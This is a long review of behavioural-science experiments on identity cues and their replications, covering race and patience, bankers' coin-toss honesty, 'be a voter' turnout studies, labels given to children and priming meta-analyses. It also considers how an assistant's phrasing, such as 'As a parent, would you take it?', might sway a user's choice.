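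The gender questions had no significant effect on men's or women's patience or willingness to take risks. This was surprising because women tend to make more cautious choices than men in laboratory experiments, and one explanation is that people expect women to be cautious. The weighting model allows several explanations for the null result. The norm for women may be no more cautious than these women already were, gender may be on people's minds so often that another reminder adds little, or asking for an opinion about dormitory floors may be too weak a cue.

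Benjamin and colleagues divided Black students into 53 from immigrant families and 71 who were US-born with two US-born parents. Race questions made the non-immigrant group more patient but had no significant effect on the immigrant group's patience. At Temple, the median interest rate that non-immigrant Black students required for waiting a week fell from 23.2 to 10.9 percent.

Depending on the group, between 35 and 53 percent of students said afterwards that they had some doubts about whether they would receive the money. A student who doubts that a later cheque is good should take the money now, which looks the same as impatience. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without the doubters, and the results for non-immigrant Black students changed.

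| Non-immigrant Black students | Interest rate required for waiting | Extra return required for a gamble |
|---|---|---|
| All | Fell by about half | No significant change |
| Only those who believed they would be paid | Similar fall, but not significant | Rose by 23 percentage points |

An increase of 23 percentage points means that a student choosing between a certain $1 and a coin toss would need a prize 46 cents larger to choose the toss. White students who believed they would be paid also became more patient after the race questions, although white students as a whole did not. The researchers advise caution about the smaller sample. Leaving out the doubters removed a lot of data, and some students may have become sceptical only when they were asked about the payments.

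The main finding also changed between drafts. Benjamin and colleagues reported in the abstract of their April 2008 draft that race cues led non-immigrant Black participants to make more risk-averse choices. In the abstract of the September 2009 revision, they instead reported more patient choices, and in its conclusion they called the evidence on risk suggestive. The finding that Asian-American students became more patient appeared in their August 2007 draft and in both later versions.

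A change like this does not mean anyone did anything wrong, and the 2009 text contains both results and explains which students each comes from. But the change shows how many results the researchers could have emphasized. With five groups and two kinds of preference, there are ten comparisons in the full sample alone. If no cue had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 40 percent. An effect in either direction would also have been easy to explain, since the economist Thomas Sowell had argued that Black American norms favour impatience, and other writers, such as Cornel West, had described patience as central to them.

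To check whether chance was responsible, Benjamin and colleagues looked at the two universities separately. The race questions cut the interest rate that non-immigrant Black students required by about 80 percent at Michigan, but by only about 25 percent at Temple, where the fall was not significant. The difference between the effects on non-immigrant and immigrant Black students was only marginally significant, at the 10 percent level, so the claim that race cues affect one group and not the other is weaker than the separate results for each group suggest.

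The experiment gives some evidence about how long a cue lasts. The order of the tasks varied, so some students made their choices about waiting soon after the cue and others up to about 12 minutes later. The effect had not faded by then. If anything, it was larger, mostly because the control group had become less patient. Twelve minutes may be too short to see a cue wear off.

The race questions could also have made students anxious, and anxious people may choose differently about money. Benjamin and colleagues gave everyone a short anxiety questionnaire and a mathematics quiz, and the cues affected scores on neither. This makes anxiety an unlikely explanation, though the quiz came so late that a brief effect on performance might have worn off.

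### The 2026 replication

Nathan Fiala and colleagues tested the findings of Benjamin and colleagues with new data and concluded in 2026 that the main results did not hold up. The work was part of SCORE, a large project funded by the US Defense Department's research agency to assess how far published claims in the social sciences can be trusted.

In the replication project reported in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), teams used the original materials where they could get them and registered their design and analysis before they began. Independent reviewers checked each plan, as did at least one of the original researchers if any were willing. A typical replication had a better than 99 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. About half of the papers in the project replicated.

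Tyner and colleagues warn that a single failed replication does not prove the original claim wrong. The new study can miss a real effect by chance, or differ from the original in an important way that nobody noticed. In this case, for example, what Asian-American students think their group expects of them may have changed since the 2000s, or may be different outside Harvard.

But the original evidence was too weak to easily withstand a failed replication. With 71 Asian-American students in two groups, only a large difference could have reached statistical significance, so the first published estimate was probably too high even if the effect was real. If the effect is real but depends on conditions that nobody has identified, it is of little use for predicting what other people will do, including whether asking Asian-American savers about their family's languages would make them more patient.

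Benjamin and colleagues suggested that such effects could matter because most people rarely change how much they save for retirement after they enrol in a plan. A worker who is thinking of an identity they associate with patience on the day they enrol may save more for decades, long after they have stopped thinking about that identity. The failed replication leaves little support for this idea in the case of ethnicity. The reasoning would still apply to any cue that does affect choices, and to other decisions that people make once and seldom revisit, such as accepting a job.

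### Parents and risk

Richard Eibach and Steven Mock's experiment is the closest of these to the question "As a parent, would you take it?" In *The Vigilant Parent* (2011), they reported that parents who had their parental role in mind saw more risk around them, made more cautious choices and trusted strangers less than parents who did not.

Comparing parents with non-parents gives only weak evidence about the effect of thinking as a parent, because the two groups also differ in age, income and much else. Eibach and Mock avoided this problem by randomly choosing which parents to remind that they were parents and comparing them with parents who got no reminder.

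The result fits several of the theories. A reminder might make parents follow a norm that parents should be careful, or it might make them think of a particular child and what an accident would do to that child. The reminded parents may also have been reasonable, since someone with young children has more to lose from an accident. The parents who weren't reminded may have overlooked this.

More caution could lead the user with the job offer to accept or decline it, because leaving a familiar employer is risky, and so is turning down 20% more pay with two children to support.

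### Bankers and a coin toss

In 2014, Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal published an experiment in *Nature* with 128 employees of a large international bank. About half of them answered seven questions about their work, such as which bank employed them and what they did there. The others answered seven questions unrelated to work, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. For each toss, they knew in advance whether heads or tails would win, and each win was worth about $20. They were paid only if they reported at least as many wins as a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial, a rule the researchers added to imitate competition in banking.

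Nobody could catch an individual employee lying, because anyone can win eight tosses out of ten by luck. But if a group reports honestly, its share of wins should be close to 50 percent. Employees who had answered questions about television reported 51.6 percent, while those who had answered questions about their work reported 58.2 percent. If half of the second group's tosses really won, they reported about one in six of their losing tosses as wins. The difference between the groups is about two thirds of a toss per person, or $13.

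The researchers ran the same experiment with employees from other industries, and questions about their work did not make them report more wins. This helps rule out the idea that thinking about any job makes people want to earn more, or that the competitive rule was responsible, since the other employees faced the same rule. Questions about banking did not make students less honest either, so the cue seems to have worked only on bankers. Cohn and colleagues concluded that the culture of the banking industry weakens its employees' honesty.

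That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment showed. The employees came from one bank, which may have had an unusual culture. They may also have been responding to what the public thinks of bankers. In the years after the financial crisis, a reminder of their job might well have brought to mind newspaper stories about greedy bankers. If so, their identity as bankers still affected their behavior, but through the public image of bankers rather than through how bankers treat each other at work.

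Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo tried to replicate the result in 2019 with 768 bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. They found no significant increase in dishonesty when the bankers had their profession in mind. Their sample was six times as large as the original, so its size does not obviously explain the failure to replicate.

Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal replied that the banks had selected themselves into the study. A bank that suspects its staff of dishonesty has a good reason to turn down researchers who want to measure it, so the banks that agreed may have been more honest. This is plausible, and it would explain why the cue had no effect. If the norm at a bank is to report coin tosses honestly, thinking about the bank gives its employees no reason to cheat.

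The reply is not enough to support the broad claim about banking, though. Rahwan and colleagues assigned the questions at random within the banks that took part, so their result is still good evidence about those banks. If some banks have an honest culture and others don't, reminding people that they are bankers has no single effect, and a study of one bank could not have shown what the whole industry is like. Reminders of being a parent or an engineer probably vary in their effects too, because people have different ideas about what a good parent or engineer does.

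### How the experiments dealt with demand effects

To keep participants from guessing the hypothesis and trying to confirm it, researchers most often disguised the purpose of their questions. They did not tell the Harvard students that questions about languages had anything to do with money, or the bank employees that questions about their work had anything to do with coin tosses. The surveys on dormitories and politics were also well disguised, though a student might have noticed that the researchers seemed to want serious answers.

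Benjamin and colleagues also asked the Michigan students whether, while choosing, they had thought about what the researchers wanted. Ninety percent said no. None of the others guessed anything related to race or gender, and excluding those students did not change the results much. This is useful evidence, but people do not always notice what influences them, and it is more flattering to say "I was making the choice I wanted to make." The researchers did not report a similar check at Harvard, where they found their clearest effect. The experimenter there was also a fellow undergraduate, whom some of the students may have wanted to help.

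Paying people for their choices should make them less willing to choose something they do not want just to please a researcher, but how much less depends on the amount of money at stake. At Harvard, only one choice in 64 counted toward payment, and the choices that the cue changed were often worth a few cents, so a student could have pleased the researchers while giving up almost nothing. The bankers had a stronger incentive, because they could gain up to $200. Someone who wants to impress a researcher would also normally try to look honest. A demand effect of that kind would have hidden the cheating, so it is a poor explanation for the cheating that Cohn and colleagues found.

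Comparing people who hold an identity with people who do not is limited evidence on whether participants are responding to a hint about the study's purpose, because the two groups may take different hints from the same question. White students did not respond to the ethnicity questions, but an Asian-American student might have thought "they want to see whether Asians are careful with money", which would not have occurred to a white student. The finding that only strong identifiers respond is better evidence against this explanation, because someone who barely identifies as Asian-American could take the same hint. Even so, strong identifiers may care more about making their group look good, and so be more likely to act on the hint.

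Some cues inherently give people information about how others will behave. Shafir mentions an experiment by Ross and Ward in which people played a prisoner's dilemma called either the "Wall Street" game or the "community" game. People cooperated less in the Wall Street game, and Shafir suggests that the name brought out a competitive identity. But the name also gives each player an idea of how the other will play, and a player who expects betrayal has a good reason not to cooperate, so the name could change players' choices without changing how they think of themselves.

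"As a parent, would you take the job?" is more like the name of that game than a questionnaire about languages, because it mentions the identity in the same sentence as the choice. The user can easily wonder why the assistant brought it up. To find out how much of the effect comes from a hint about the expected answer, researchers could give parents three versions of the job question. One group would read "As a parent, would you take it?", another just "Would you take it?", and a third the plain question with a note that the researchers expect most people to refuse. If the note changed hardly any answers but "As a parent" changed many, a wish to please would be an unlikely explanation. If both changed about as many answers, the parents might have refused for the same reason, and the researchers would need to ask them again a week later, in private and without either phrase, to see whether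 they still wanted to refuse.

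## Questions and remarks that tell people who they are

The phrase "As someone who values health" names an identity directly, while a questionnaire about family languages prompts people to think of one themselves. Psychologists have tried similarly direct wording on voters, donors and schoolchildren.

### "Be a voter" and "vote"

The best-known experiments changed only a few words. Bryan, Walton and colleagues (2011), in *Motivating Voter Turnout by Invoking the Self*, gave people ten survey questions about a coming election. Half read questions such as "How important is it to you to be a voter in the upcoming election?" The other half read the same questions with "to vote" in place of "to be a voter". Earlier research had suggested that people see a trait as stronger and more lasting when they describe it with a noun ("I am a basketball fan") than with a verb ("I watch a lot of basketball").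 The researchers expected "be a voter" to make voting feel like a chance to be a certain kind of person.

In the first experiment, with 34 people, those who read the noun were more interested in registering to vote than those who read the verb (4.4 against 3.4 on a five-point scale). The next two experiments used official records to see who had voted. Among 88 Californians in the 2008 presidential election, turnout was 95.5 percent with the noun and 81.8 percent with the verb. Among 214 people in New Jersey's 2009 election for governor, turnout was 89.9 percent with the noun and 79.0 percent with the verb.

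These differences are far larger than the usual effect of attempts to raise turnout, which *Big if true* (Gelman, Bullock and Sood, 2026) puts at between zero and four percentage points. The samples were also small. If the two California groups were the same size, the percentages correspond to 42 people out of 44 and 36 out of 44, a difference of six voters.

All three results were only just statistically significant, with p-values of .044, .018 and .027. Replication Index's blog post *Christopher J. Bryan claims replicators p-hack to get non-significant results* (2019) treats this as a sign that the researchers tried several analyses and reported the ones that worked. It estimates that each experiment had between a 52 and a 66 percent chance of reaching significance, even if the effects were as large as they appeared. But the chance of all three reaching significance would then be about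 21 percent, which is not remarkably low. The p-values are a reason to want a larger experiment, but they prove little by themselves.

The researchers also compared the noun only with the verb and had no group that answered neither version, as noted in a commentary on the political science site Good Authority. The noun might therefore have raised turnout, or the verb might have lowered it.

### The first replication

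Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in the 2014 primary elections in Michigan, Missouri and Tennessee. In *A field experiment shows that subtle linguistic cues might not affect voter behavior*, callers read the same ten questions to 4,468 registered voters by phone. Turnout was 30.1 percent with the noun and 31.1 percent with the verb. Allowing for chance, the noun's effect compared with the verb could be anything from lowering turnout by about 4 percentage points to raising it by about 2.

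This team did include people who heard neither version. One group answered a question about trips to the grocery store, and another heard a short reminder of the election that said many people were expected to vote. The reminder raised turnout by 2.1 points compared with the grocery question, so it was possible to influence these voters. Turnout was also 0.9 points higher with the noun survey and 1.3 points higher with the verb survey than with the grocery question, but either difference could easily be due to chance.

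On seven of the ten questions, people who heard the noun did give more positive answers about taking part in the election. Gerber and colleagues took this as a sign that people had noticed the wording. Their attitudes may not have changed, because "How important is it to you to be a voter?" is a slightly different question from "How important is it to you to vote?" Either way, the more positive answers did not lead to more votes. If an assistant's cue works like this, the user will sound more committed to a value without becoming more likely to act on it.

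### Does the election have to matter?

Bryan, Walton and Dweck replied that nobody should have expected an effect in those primaries. Nearly half had only one candidate, and fewer than a tenth were close enough to attract much public attention. They argued that people will want to claim the identity "voter" only when the election seems important. They also ran a survey in which people said being a voter would mean more to them in a close race for governor than in an uncompetitive primary.

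The team already had the idea that an identity has to be attractive. One of them had said in National Geographic's *The power of nouns* that labels like "environmentalist" did not seem desirable enough to work. But the 2011 paper had not mentioned close elections as a condition. Gerber, Huber and colleagues pointed this out in *Reply to Bryan et al* (2016) and looked separately at the districts where a primary had been decided by less than 5 percent. The difference between noun and verb among the 829 people in those districts was 0.2 points.

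They also calculated the share of would-be nonvoters who voted because of the noun. In California, only 18.2 percent of the verb group didn't vote, so a rise of 13.7 points means that this share was three quarters. The same calculation gives about half for New Jersey. In a presidential election, campaigns and the news have already reached nearly everyone, which is why experimenters usually find smaller effects in big elections than in minor ones.

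The objection shows that an experiment on low-interest primaries is weak evidence about presidential elections. But it provides no evidence that the effect exists in presidential elections, and the arithmetic makes an effect of the original size hard to believe in any election.

### One set of data and two conclusions

For their second attempt, the political scientists chose more prominent elections and went back to an online survey. *Do Subtle Linguistic Interventions Priming a Social Identity as a Voter* (Gerber, Huber and Fang, 2018) covers 3,078 people in the 2015 elections for governor in Kentucky, Louisiana and Mississippi and for mayor in Houston. The researchers again found no evidence that the noun raised turnout.

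Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, analysed the same data and concluded that the replication had succeeded. They first objected to its timing. In the original experiments, people who had not yet voted took the survey on the day before the election or before nine o'clock on election morning. The replication ran from three days before the election until the polls closed, and did not screen out people who had already voted. In Houston, 39 percent of all votes were cast before the study began, so the wording could not have affected whether those people voted.

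When they kept only the people who took the survey on the day before the election, turnout was 5.8 percentage points higher with the noun. The p-value was .036 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The more common two-tailed test would give about .07, above the usual .05 threshold. Their choice of test was defensible, since a replication predicts a direction and a textbook that Gerber co-wrote recommends one-tailed tests for this kind of experiment.

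The second complaint was that Gerber and colleagues had adjusted for 95 control variables, many of which overlapped heavily, such as whether a person had voted in each of 15 earlier elections. To see how much this mattered, Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien ran 1,200 versions of the analysis with different controls and days. The median effect was 2.9 points in favour of the noun. When they repeated everything with the noun and verb labels randomly shuffled, a median that large came up in only 2.4 percent of 10,000 shuffles. The versions that used the 95 controls gave far lower estimates than any others.

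The median effect rose to 4.2 points in the versions limited to people who took the survey one or two days before the election. There seemed to be no effect on people who took it three days before.

The reanalysis makes a serious criticism by showing that the 2018 finding of "no effect" depended on an unusual set of controls, but its evidence that there was an effect is weaker. All 1,200 analyses used the same 3,078 people, so if chance had put a few extra keen voters in the noun group, they would affect most of the results. The researchers also found the difference between two days and three by looking at the data, although they used a method designed to avoid false discoveries. Settling the matter required a new experiment, with the analysis chosen in advance.

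### The presidential election of 2016

Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020) report a test of this kind in *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues*. They preregistered the design and analysis, and surveyed 2,219 registered voters in seven states online the day before the 2016 presidential election. Turnout was 75.9 percent among people whose questions used the noun, 78.5 percent among those whose questions used the verb, and 77.8 percent among those who answered questions about shopping.

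The standard error of the difference between noun and verb was 2 points, so the data are consistent with a true effect of the noun between about −6.5 and +1.3 points. That range excludes the original 11 and 14 points and the 4.2 points from the reanalysis.

| Election | People compared | Noun minus verb, in points |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2008 | 88 | +13.7 |
| New Jersey, 2009 | 214 | +10.9 |
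| Three states' primaries, 2014 | 4,468 | −1.0 |
| Three governors and a mayor, 2015 | 3,078 | −2 as first published, +2.9 as the median of the reanalysis |
| Presidential election in seven states, 2016 | 1,678 | −2.6 |

There is still some case for the noun effect. In the three states where forecasters expected a close race (Michigan, Ohio and Pennsylvania), turnout was 0.8 points higher with the noun, with a standard error of 2.9, so an effect of 4 points in close races remains possible, but one of 11 does not. In Ohio alone, turnout was 10.7 points higher, but the difference fell to 4.9 points and was no longer significant after the team adjusted for voters' backgrounds. With seven states to look at, there is also about a 30 percent chance that at least one will pass a one-tailed test by luck. The team also excluded people who had voted by mail in 2014, which is a rougher filter than asking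 people whether they had already voted this time.

The reanalysis gives an effect of 5.8 points for the day before the election. Averaging that with the −2.6 points from 2016, giving more weight to the more precise estimate, yields −0.3 points, with a plausible range from about −3.6 to +3.1. So the best estimate is close to zero even on a generous reading of the 2015 data.

Gelman and colleagues give a more general reason for doubt. If many trivial features of a situation each had a large effect on behavior, the effects would interfere with one another, and an experiment on any single feature would produce unstable results. The same reasoning applies to identity cues, since the user with the job offer will have seen dozens of reminders of work and family on the day the assistant asks.

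### Labels that follow an act

People asked to "be a voter" can earn that identity by voting, whereas people given a value label are told they already have the identity. In an experiment Robert Kraut published in 1973, canvassers asked people to donate to charity. They told some of those who gave that they were generous and some of those who refused that they were uncharitable, and they gave the rest no label. When someone later asked for money for a second charity, the labeled donors gave more than the unlabeled donors, and the labeled refusers gave less than the unlabeled refusers.

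Every label in Kraut's experiment matched what the person had just done. Nobody who had refused to give was called generous, so the experiment cannot show whether a label works without an act to support it. The effect on refusers also has a simpler explanation, since people who have just been insulted may be less willing to give.

Two years later Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diana Bolen compared labels with instructions in three fifth-grade classes. Over several days, adults at the school repeatedly told one class that it was neat and tidy, and another that it should be. The third class heard neither message. The class told it was tidy littered less and picked up more than either of the others.

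This experiment is more informative than most because it included a class that was told to be tidy. Those children knew at least as well as the others what the adults wanted, so if the children were simply trying to please, this class should have been just as tidy. Miller and colleagues suggested that telling children they should be tidy implies that they are not, while telling them they are tidy hides the attempt to persuade. However, each message went to only one class, and classes can differ for many reasons, including how much the children copy each other. In a second study, on second-graders and mathematics, telling children that they were able or hard-working also worked better than urging them to be. Plain rewards for solving problems worked well too.

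If the explanation is right, "As someone who values health, would you take it?" could influence a user more than "You should think about your health." The user can recognize the second sentence as advice and disagree with it, but the only thing to disagree with in the first is a flattering description of them.

Neither study assigned labels at random, regardless of how people had behaved. Alice Tybout and Richard Yalch came closer in 1980. They interviewed people before an election, then told a randomly chosen half that their answers marked them as above-average citizens who were likely to vote, and the rest that they were about average. People given the better label were more likely to vote, although the label had nothing to do with their answers. The experiment was small by the standards of later turnout research, and given the history of "be a voter", it would be unwise to rely on the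 size or even the direction of the effect.

### Helpers who spill the milk

A label that encourages people may discourage them when things go badly. In 2014 Bryan, Allison Master and Walton reported that children aged three to six helped more after an adult talked about "being a helper" than after an adult talked about "helping". Children who heard the verb helped no more than children to whom the adult had not mentioned helping.

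In *Asking Children to "Be Helpers" Can Backfire After Setbacks*, Foster-Hanson, Cimpian and colleagues (2020) ran two studies with 139 children aged four and five to test what happens when attempts to help fail. In the first study, an adult asked children either to "be helpers" or "to help". The children then acted out scenes in which they succeeded, such as pouring milk, and scenes in which they failed, such as spilling it. After the failures, children asked to "be helpers" had more negative attitudes than those asked "to help".

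In the second study, children tried real tasks that went wrong. According to Education Week (2018), children who had heard the verb "to help" kept helping afterwards even when it was difficult or did them no good. Those who had heard "to be a helper" helped again only when it was easy and in their own interest, and they rated their own ability to help lower than the other children rated theirs. A child who fails after trying "to be a helper" may decide that they are not one, rather than that they had one bad attempt. In Oyserman's terms, the child would be taking the difficulty to mean that helping is not for people like them.

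The setbacks in the study may have been harder on the children than setbacks at home would be. The experimenter always reacted without emotion, while a parent or teacher might reassure the child that the task was tricky, as Young notes in *Growth mindset doesn't only apply to learning*. Adults also have decades of evidence about themselves, so one failure should count for less. Still, the finding suggests that value labels have a drawback that won't show up in an experiment that measures only the next choice. A user who accepts the description "someone who values health" and then stops exercising for a month might find it easier to drop the description than to start exercising again.

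### How a question can create a value

A question can have the effect of a label without describing anybody. In 1975 Gerald Salancik and Mary Conway asked students which statements about their religious behaviour were true of them. For some students, the researchers put "on occasion" in the statements about religious acts and "frequently" in the statements about unreligious acts. For other students, they swapped the two phrases.

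Most people can truthfully say that they do something on occasion, but fewer can say that they do it frequently. One group of students received a questionnaire that used "on occasion" in the religious statements and "frequently" in the unreligious ones, while a second group received the reverse. The first group therefore agreed with more of the religious statements and fewer of the unreligious ones. When later asked how religious they were, students in the first group also rated themselves as more religious than those in the second did. The researchers had assigned the questionnaires at random, so the difference came from the adverbs.

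The result fits self-perception theory, the psychologist Daryl Bem's proposal that people partly work out their attitudes by looking at their own behaviour, much as an observer would. The students had just seen a page of their own answers, which seemed to describe a fairly religious person. Bénabou and Tirole's account of identity starts from a similar assumption.

They overlooked how easy it had been to say yes. Suppose an assistant asks the user with the job offer, "Have you ever left work early for your children?" Perhaps 80 percent of parents who put family first would say yes, and so would 70 percent of other parents. If the user began with a 50 percent belief that they put family first, saying yes should raise it only to about 53 percent. Now suppose the assistant asks, "Do you often leave work early for your children?", and 40 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second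 would say yes. A yes should then raise the same belief to 80 percent. A user who treats the two answers as equally revealing will draw far too strong a conclusion from the first.

If the assistant then asks, "As someone who puts family first, would you take the job?", neither it nor the user has said anything false. But a different adverb could have led to a different description, and the user might have agreed with that one too.

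"Create" may be too strong a word for what happened to some of the students. They had done the things they ticked, and a student who had forgotten going to services as a child might reasonably feel more religious after the questionnaire brought it to mind. But the questionnaire reminded each student of evidence for only one side, and chance decided which side.

In 1981, Shelly Chaiken and Mark Baldwin used the same technique with questions about the environment to find out who is open to this influence. They first measured how well students' feelings about being an environmentalist matched their beliefs about it. Students whose feelings and beliefs didn't match described themselves as more or less environmentally minded depending on which questionnaire they got, while the wording hardly affected the others. It seems a question can create a value mainly where there was no settled view before.

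### Activation or attribution?

Most of these experiments cannot show whether the wording reminded people of a value they already held or gave them a new one. Bryan, Walton and colleagues wrote that people seek "to assume or affirm valued personal identities", which covers both possibilities. Reading "be a voter" can affirm an identity that a regular voter already has, but someone who has never voted can only assume it.

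Voting records can roughly separate the two groups. In the 2014 primaries, Gerber and colleagues found that among people who had voted in a primary before, turnout was 59.6 percent with the noun and 63.2 percent with the verb. Among the 388 people with no record of voting, it was 3.2 percent with the noun and 3.5 percent with the verb. Neither difference was significant. If there had been an effect, comparing the two groups would have been a good way to test activation against attribution.

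The labelling studies point towards attribution, because Tybout and Yalch's labels were unrelated to people's answers and the children were called tidy whether or not they were. But some of the voters already thought of themselves as good citizens, and some of the children already liked a clean classroom. If only those people had responded to the labels, the group averages would not show it. Summers, Smith and Reczek also found a limit on attribution. People changed their view of themselves to match what an advertisement implied about them only if it was plausible given their past behaviour.

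Chaiken and Baldwin's study comes closest to separating activation from attribution, because they measured students' attitudes before changing the wording. The wording affected only students with unsettled views, whereas the previous section reported that identity cues affect only strong identifiers. Both results can hold if the strong identifiers were responding to activation and the students with unsettled views to attribution. But having unsettled views about the environment is not the same as not valuing it, so the study did not include the group that matters most, people who don't value the environment.

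That group is people who did not already hold the value. To find them, researchers could ask several thousand people to rank ten values in a long survey on other subjects. They would wait a month so that the ranking does not act as a reminder, then offer those who had put health near the bottom an imaginary job with longer hours. A random third would read "As someone who values health, would you take it?", another third "Considering your health, would you take it?", and the rest only "Would you take it?" The second version mentions health without claiming that the reader values it, so if more people refused after the first version than after the second, the description must have made the difference.

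The label could still have changed the choice by hinting at the expected answer. To check, the researchers could tell half of the people who read the label that a computer had picked the opening phrase at random. A random phrase can still remind people of health, but it is no evidence about who they are or what anyone wants them to say. If it had no effect on the choice, activation would be an unlikely explanation. To help decide between the other two explanations, the researchers could ask people to rank the ten values again a month later, in private and apparently for another purpose. Health should rise in the ranking if people had accepted the label, but not if they had only taken the hint.

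The same experiment needs people who had ranked health near the top, since activation should affect them more. Some of them may refuse the job under every wording, so the researchers would have to choose a job that about half of each group would turn down.

They would also need about 800 people who ranked health low to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a ten-point shift between two wordings in that group. Showing that the shift is ten points larger in one group than in the other would take about 3,100 people in total. If a label changes choices by only 3 points, which is closer to what turnout campaigns achieve, even the simpler comparison of two wordings would take almost 9,000.

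## What large replications and meta-analyses show

Few experiments on identity cues have had thousands of participants. Researchers can make up for small samples with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one average, or by repeating an earlier experiment with far more people. Researchers using these two methods have reached very different answers about whether small cues change behaviour.

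### Why small published studies exaggerate

Meta-analysts need a common scale to combine a study that measured hours with one that measured dollars. Most use Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group differ. If the longest working week that parents would accept has a standard deviation of 10 hours, and adding "As a parent" to the question lowers the average by four hours, $d$ is 0.4. A one-hour drop would give a $d$ of 0.1.

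Statistical power is the chance that a study will get a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. With $n$ people in each of two groups, chance typically moves the measured $d$ by about $\sqrt{2/n}$, its standard error. A result is significant at the usual level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80 percent of studies to clear that line, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

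$$d = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{2/n}, \quad\text{so}\quad n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

An effect of 0.4 therefore takes about 98 people per group to detect, and an effect of 0.1 takes about 1,570.

Low power does the most damage when combined with publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish significant results more often than others. Imagine 1,000 experiments on a cue with a true effect of 0.1, each with 28 people per group. About 56 would produce a significant effect in the expected direction, because chance had pushed the measured $d$ above 0.52. If journals published only those 56, the average published effect would be about 0.64. If the cue did nothing, about 25 experiments would still produce a significant effect in that direction, averaging about 0.62, so someone who read only the published studies could hardly tell a small effect from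 no effect.

A meta-analysis of those studies would have the same problem, because averaging doesn't cancel errors that all go in the same direction. Meta-analysts can try to correct for the missing studies, but they have to guess how researchers and journals decided what to publish. A preregistered replication leaves researchers less freedom to search for a significant result and makes a failure harder to hide.

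### How much effects usually shrink

The SCORE project, which included the failed replication of the experiments on race and patience, shows how often social science findings replicate. Tyner and colleagues report attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They found a significant result with the original pattern for 55.1 percent of the claims. When each paper was counted once, the rate was 49.3 percent overall and 49.0 percent for psychology papers. For almost a tenth of the papers, the new result was significant but went against the original.

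The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. For an experiment with two equal groups, this is equivalent to a fall in $d$ from about 0.52 to 0.20. Detecting an effect of $d = 0.20$ takes about 390 people per group. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the project selected only positive findings, which are more likely to have been inflated by chance.

The success rate also depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions and got rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. The highest rate came from pooling the original and new data, which makes success more likely if the original effect was exaggerated. By most of the other definitions, roughly half of the published claims or fewer replicated. An identity cue whose effect halves in a replication has therefore held up no worse than most findings in social science.

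### Two reviews of priming

Priming means exposing people to a word, picture or idea in passing and then measuring something that seems unrelated. In the best-known example, from 1996, John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows reported that people walked more slowly after unscrambling sentences containing words associated with old age. The questionnaires about ethnicity and banking were also primes, though many priming studies use ideas that are not identities, such as money or God.

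Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, combined 862 effects from 351 studies that compared a prime with a neutral control and measured what people did. The average effect was 0.37, and it stayed above zero after several adjustments for publication bias. They argue that a meta-analysis does not depend on the peculiarities of any single experiment. They concluded that priming is real and that researchers should move on to studying how it works.

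Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, counted only close replications, which follow the original procedure as exactly as possible. They found 70, covering 49 original findings. The replications had more than 30,000 participants, compared with about 3,100 in the original studies. The average effect in the original studies was 0.72.

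| Who ran the replication | Replications | Significant in the original direction | Average $d$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent team | 52 | 0 | 0.002 | −0.03 to 0.03 |
| Team with an original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.58 |

If none of these primes worked, about one of the 52 independent replications should have succeeded by luck, so zero successes is unsurprising. If all the primes worked, and each replication had even a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect, the chance of all 52 missing it would be less than one in a billion.

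### Explanations for the gap

Defenders of priming have suggested that the independent teams lacked the skill of the original researchers. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that more than 160 researchers worked on the independent replications, so the skill would have to be very rare.

A better defence is that priming depends on context and the new studies differed from the old ones in some unnoticed way, but the results give this little support. A prime about old age might work on students in one country and not in another, for example. If so, some independent teams should have come across favourable conditions and found large effects while others found none. Instead, their results varied about as much as they would by chance alone. Context could still explain the failures if it had removed the effect in all 52 cases, but researchers who believe this need to specify when a prime should work.

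The original authors may know those conditions without having written them down. They also have more reason to want a success, and their 12 significant replications were small, with a median of 60 participants against 132 for the rest. If all 18 of their replications had 60 participants and a true effect of 0.40, about six should have succeeded. Twelve did, which suggests that some failures went unpublished or that the researchers had some freedom in choosing their analyses. It could also mean that a few of the primes had much larger effects. Of the 27 preregistered replications in the review, one succeeded.

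Defenders of priming have a stronger objection to the choice of findings. The independent teams tested 35 findings, probably including some they already doubted, so other primes might do better. Mac Giolla and colleagues accept that the 35 were not a random sample, but argue that the burden of proof now lies with those who believe in priming, who could meet it by having an independent team test their most reliable prime.

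Replication Index's *Priming*, a blog post, makes a similar demand of Dai and colleagues. (Its author says that two psychology journals were not interested in a critique.) The post argues that predicting what the next study will find takes more than an average above zero. It requires a prediction interval, the range in which the new study's true effect will probably fall. If effects vary a lot, this interval can include zero even when the average is clearly positive. In Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), the interval for the 15 tests of old-age primes up to 2012 runs from −0.1 to 1.0. A team that found no slowing in 2012 therefore did not contradict the earlier evidence, although psychologists treated its result as a shock.

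According to the critique, one of Dai and colleagues' corrections for publication bias lowered the average from 0.37 to 0.29. Only three of their 224 reports were preregistered, and those averaged about 0.02. The critique calls this contrast fatal, but three reports are too few to show that on their own. The 27 preregistered replications in the other review are stronger evidence. They also averaged 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.17, which excludes even the corrected 0.29.

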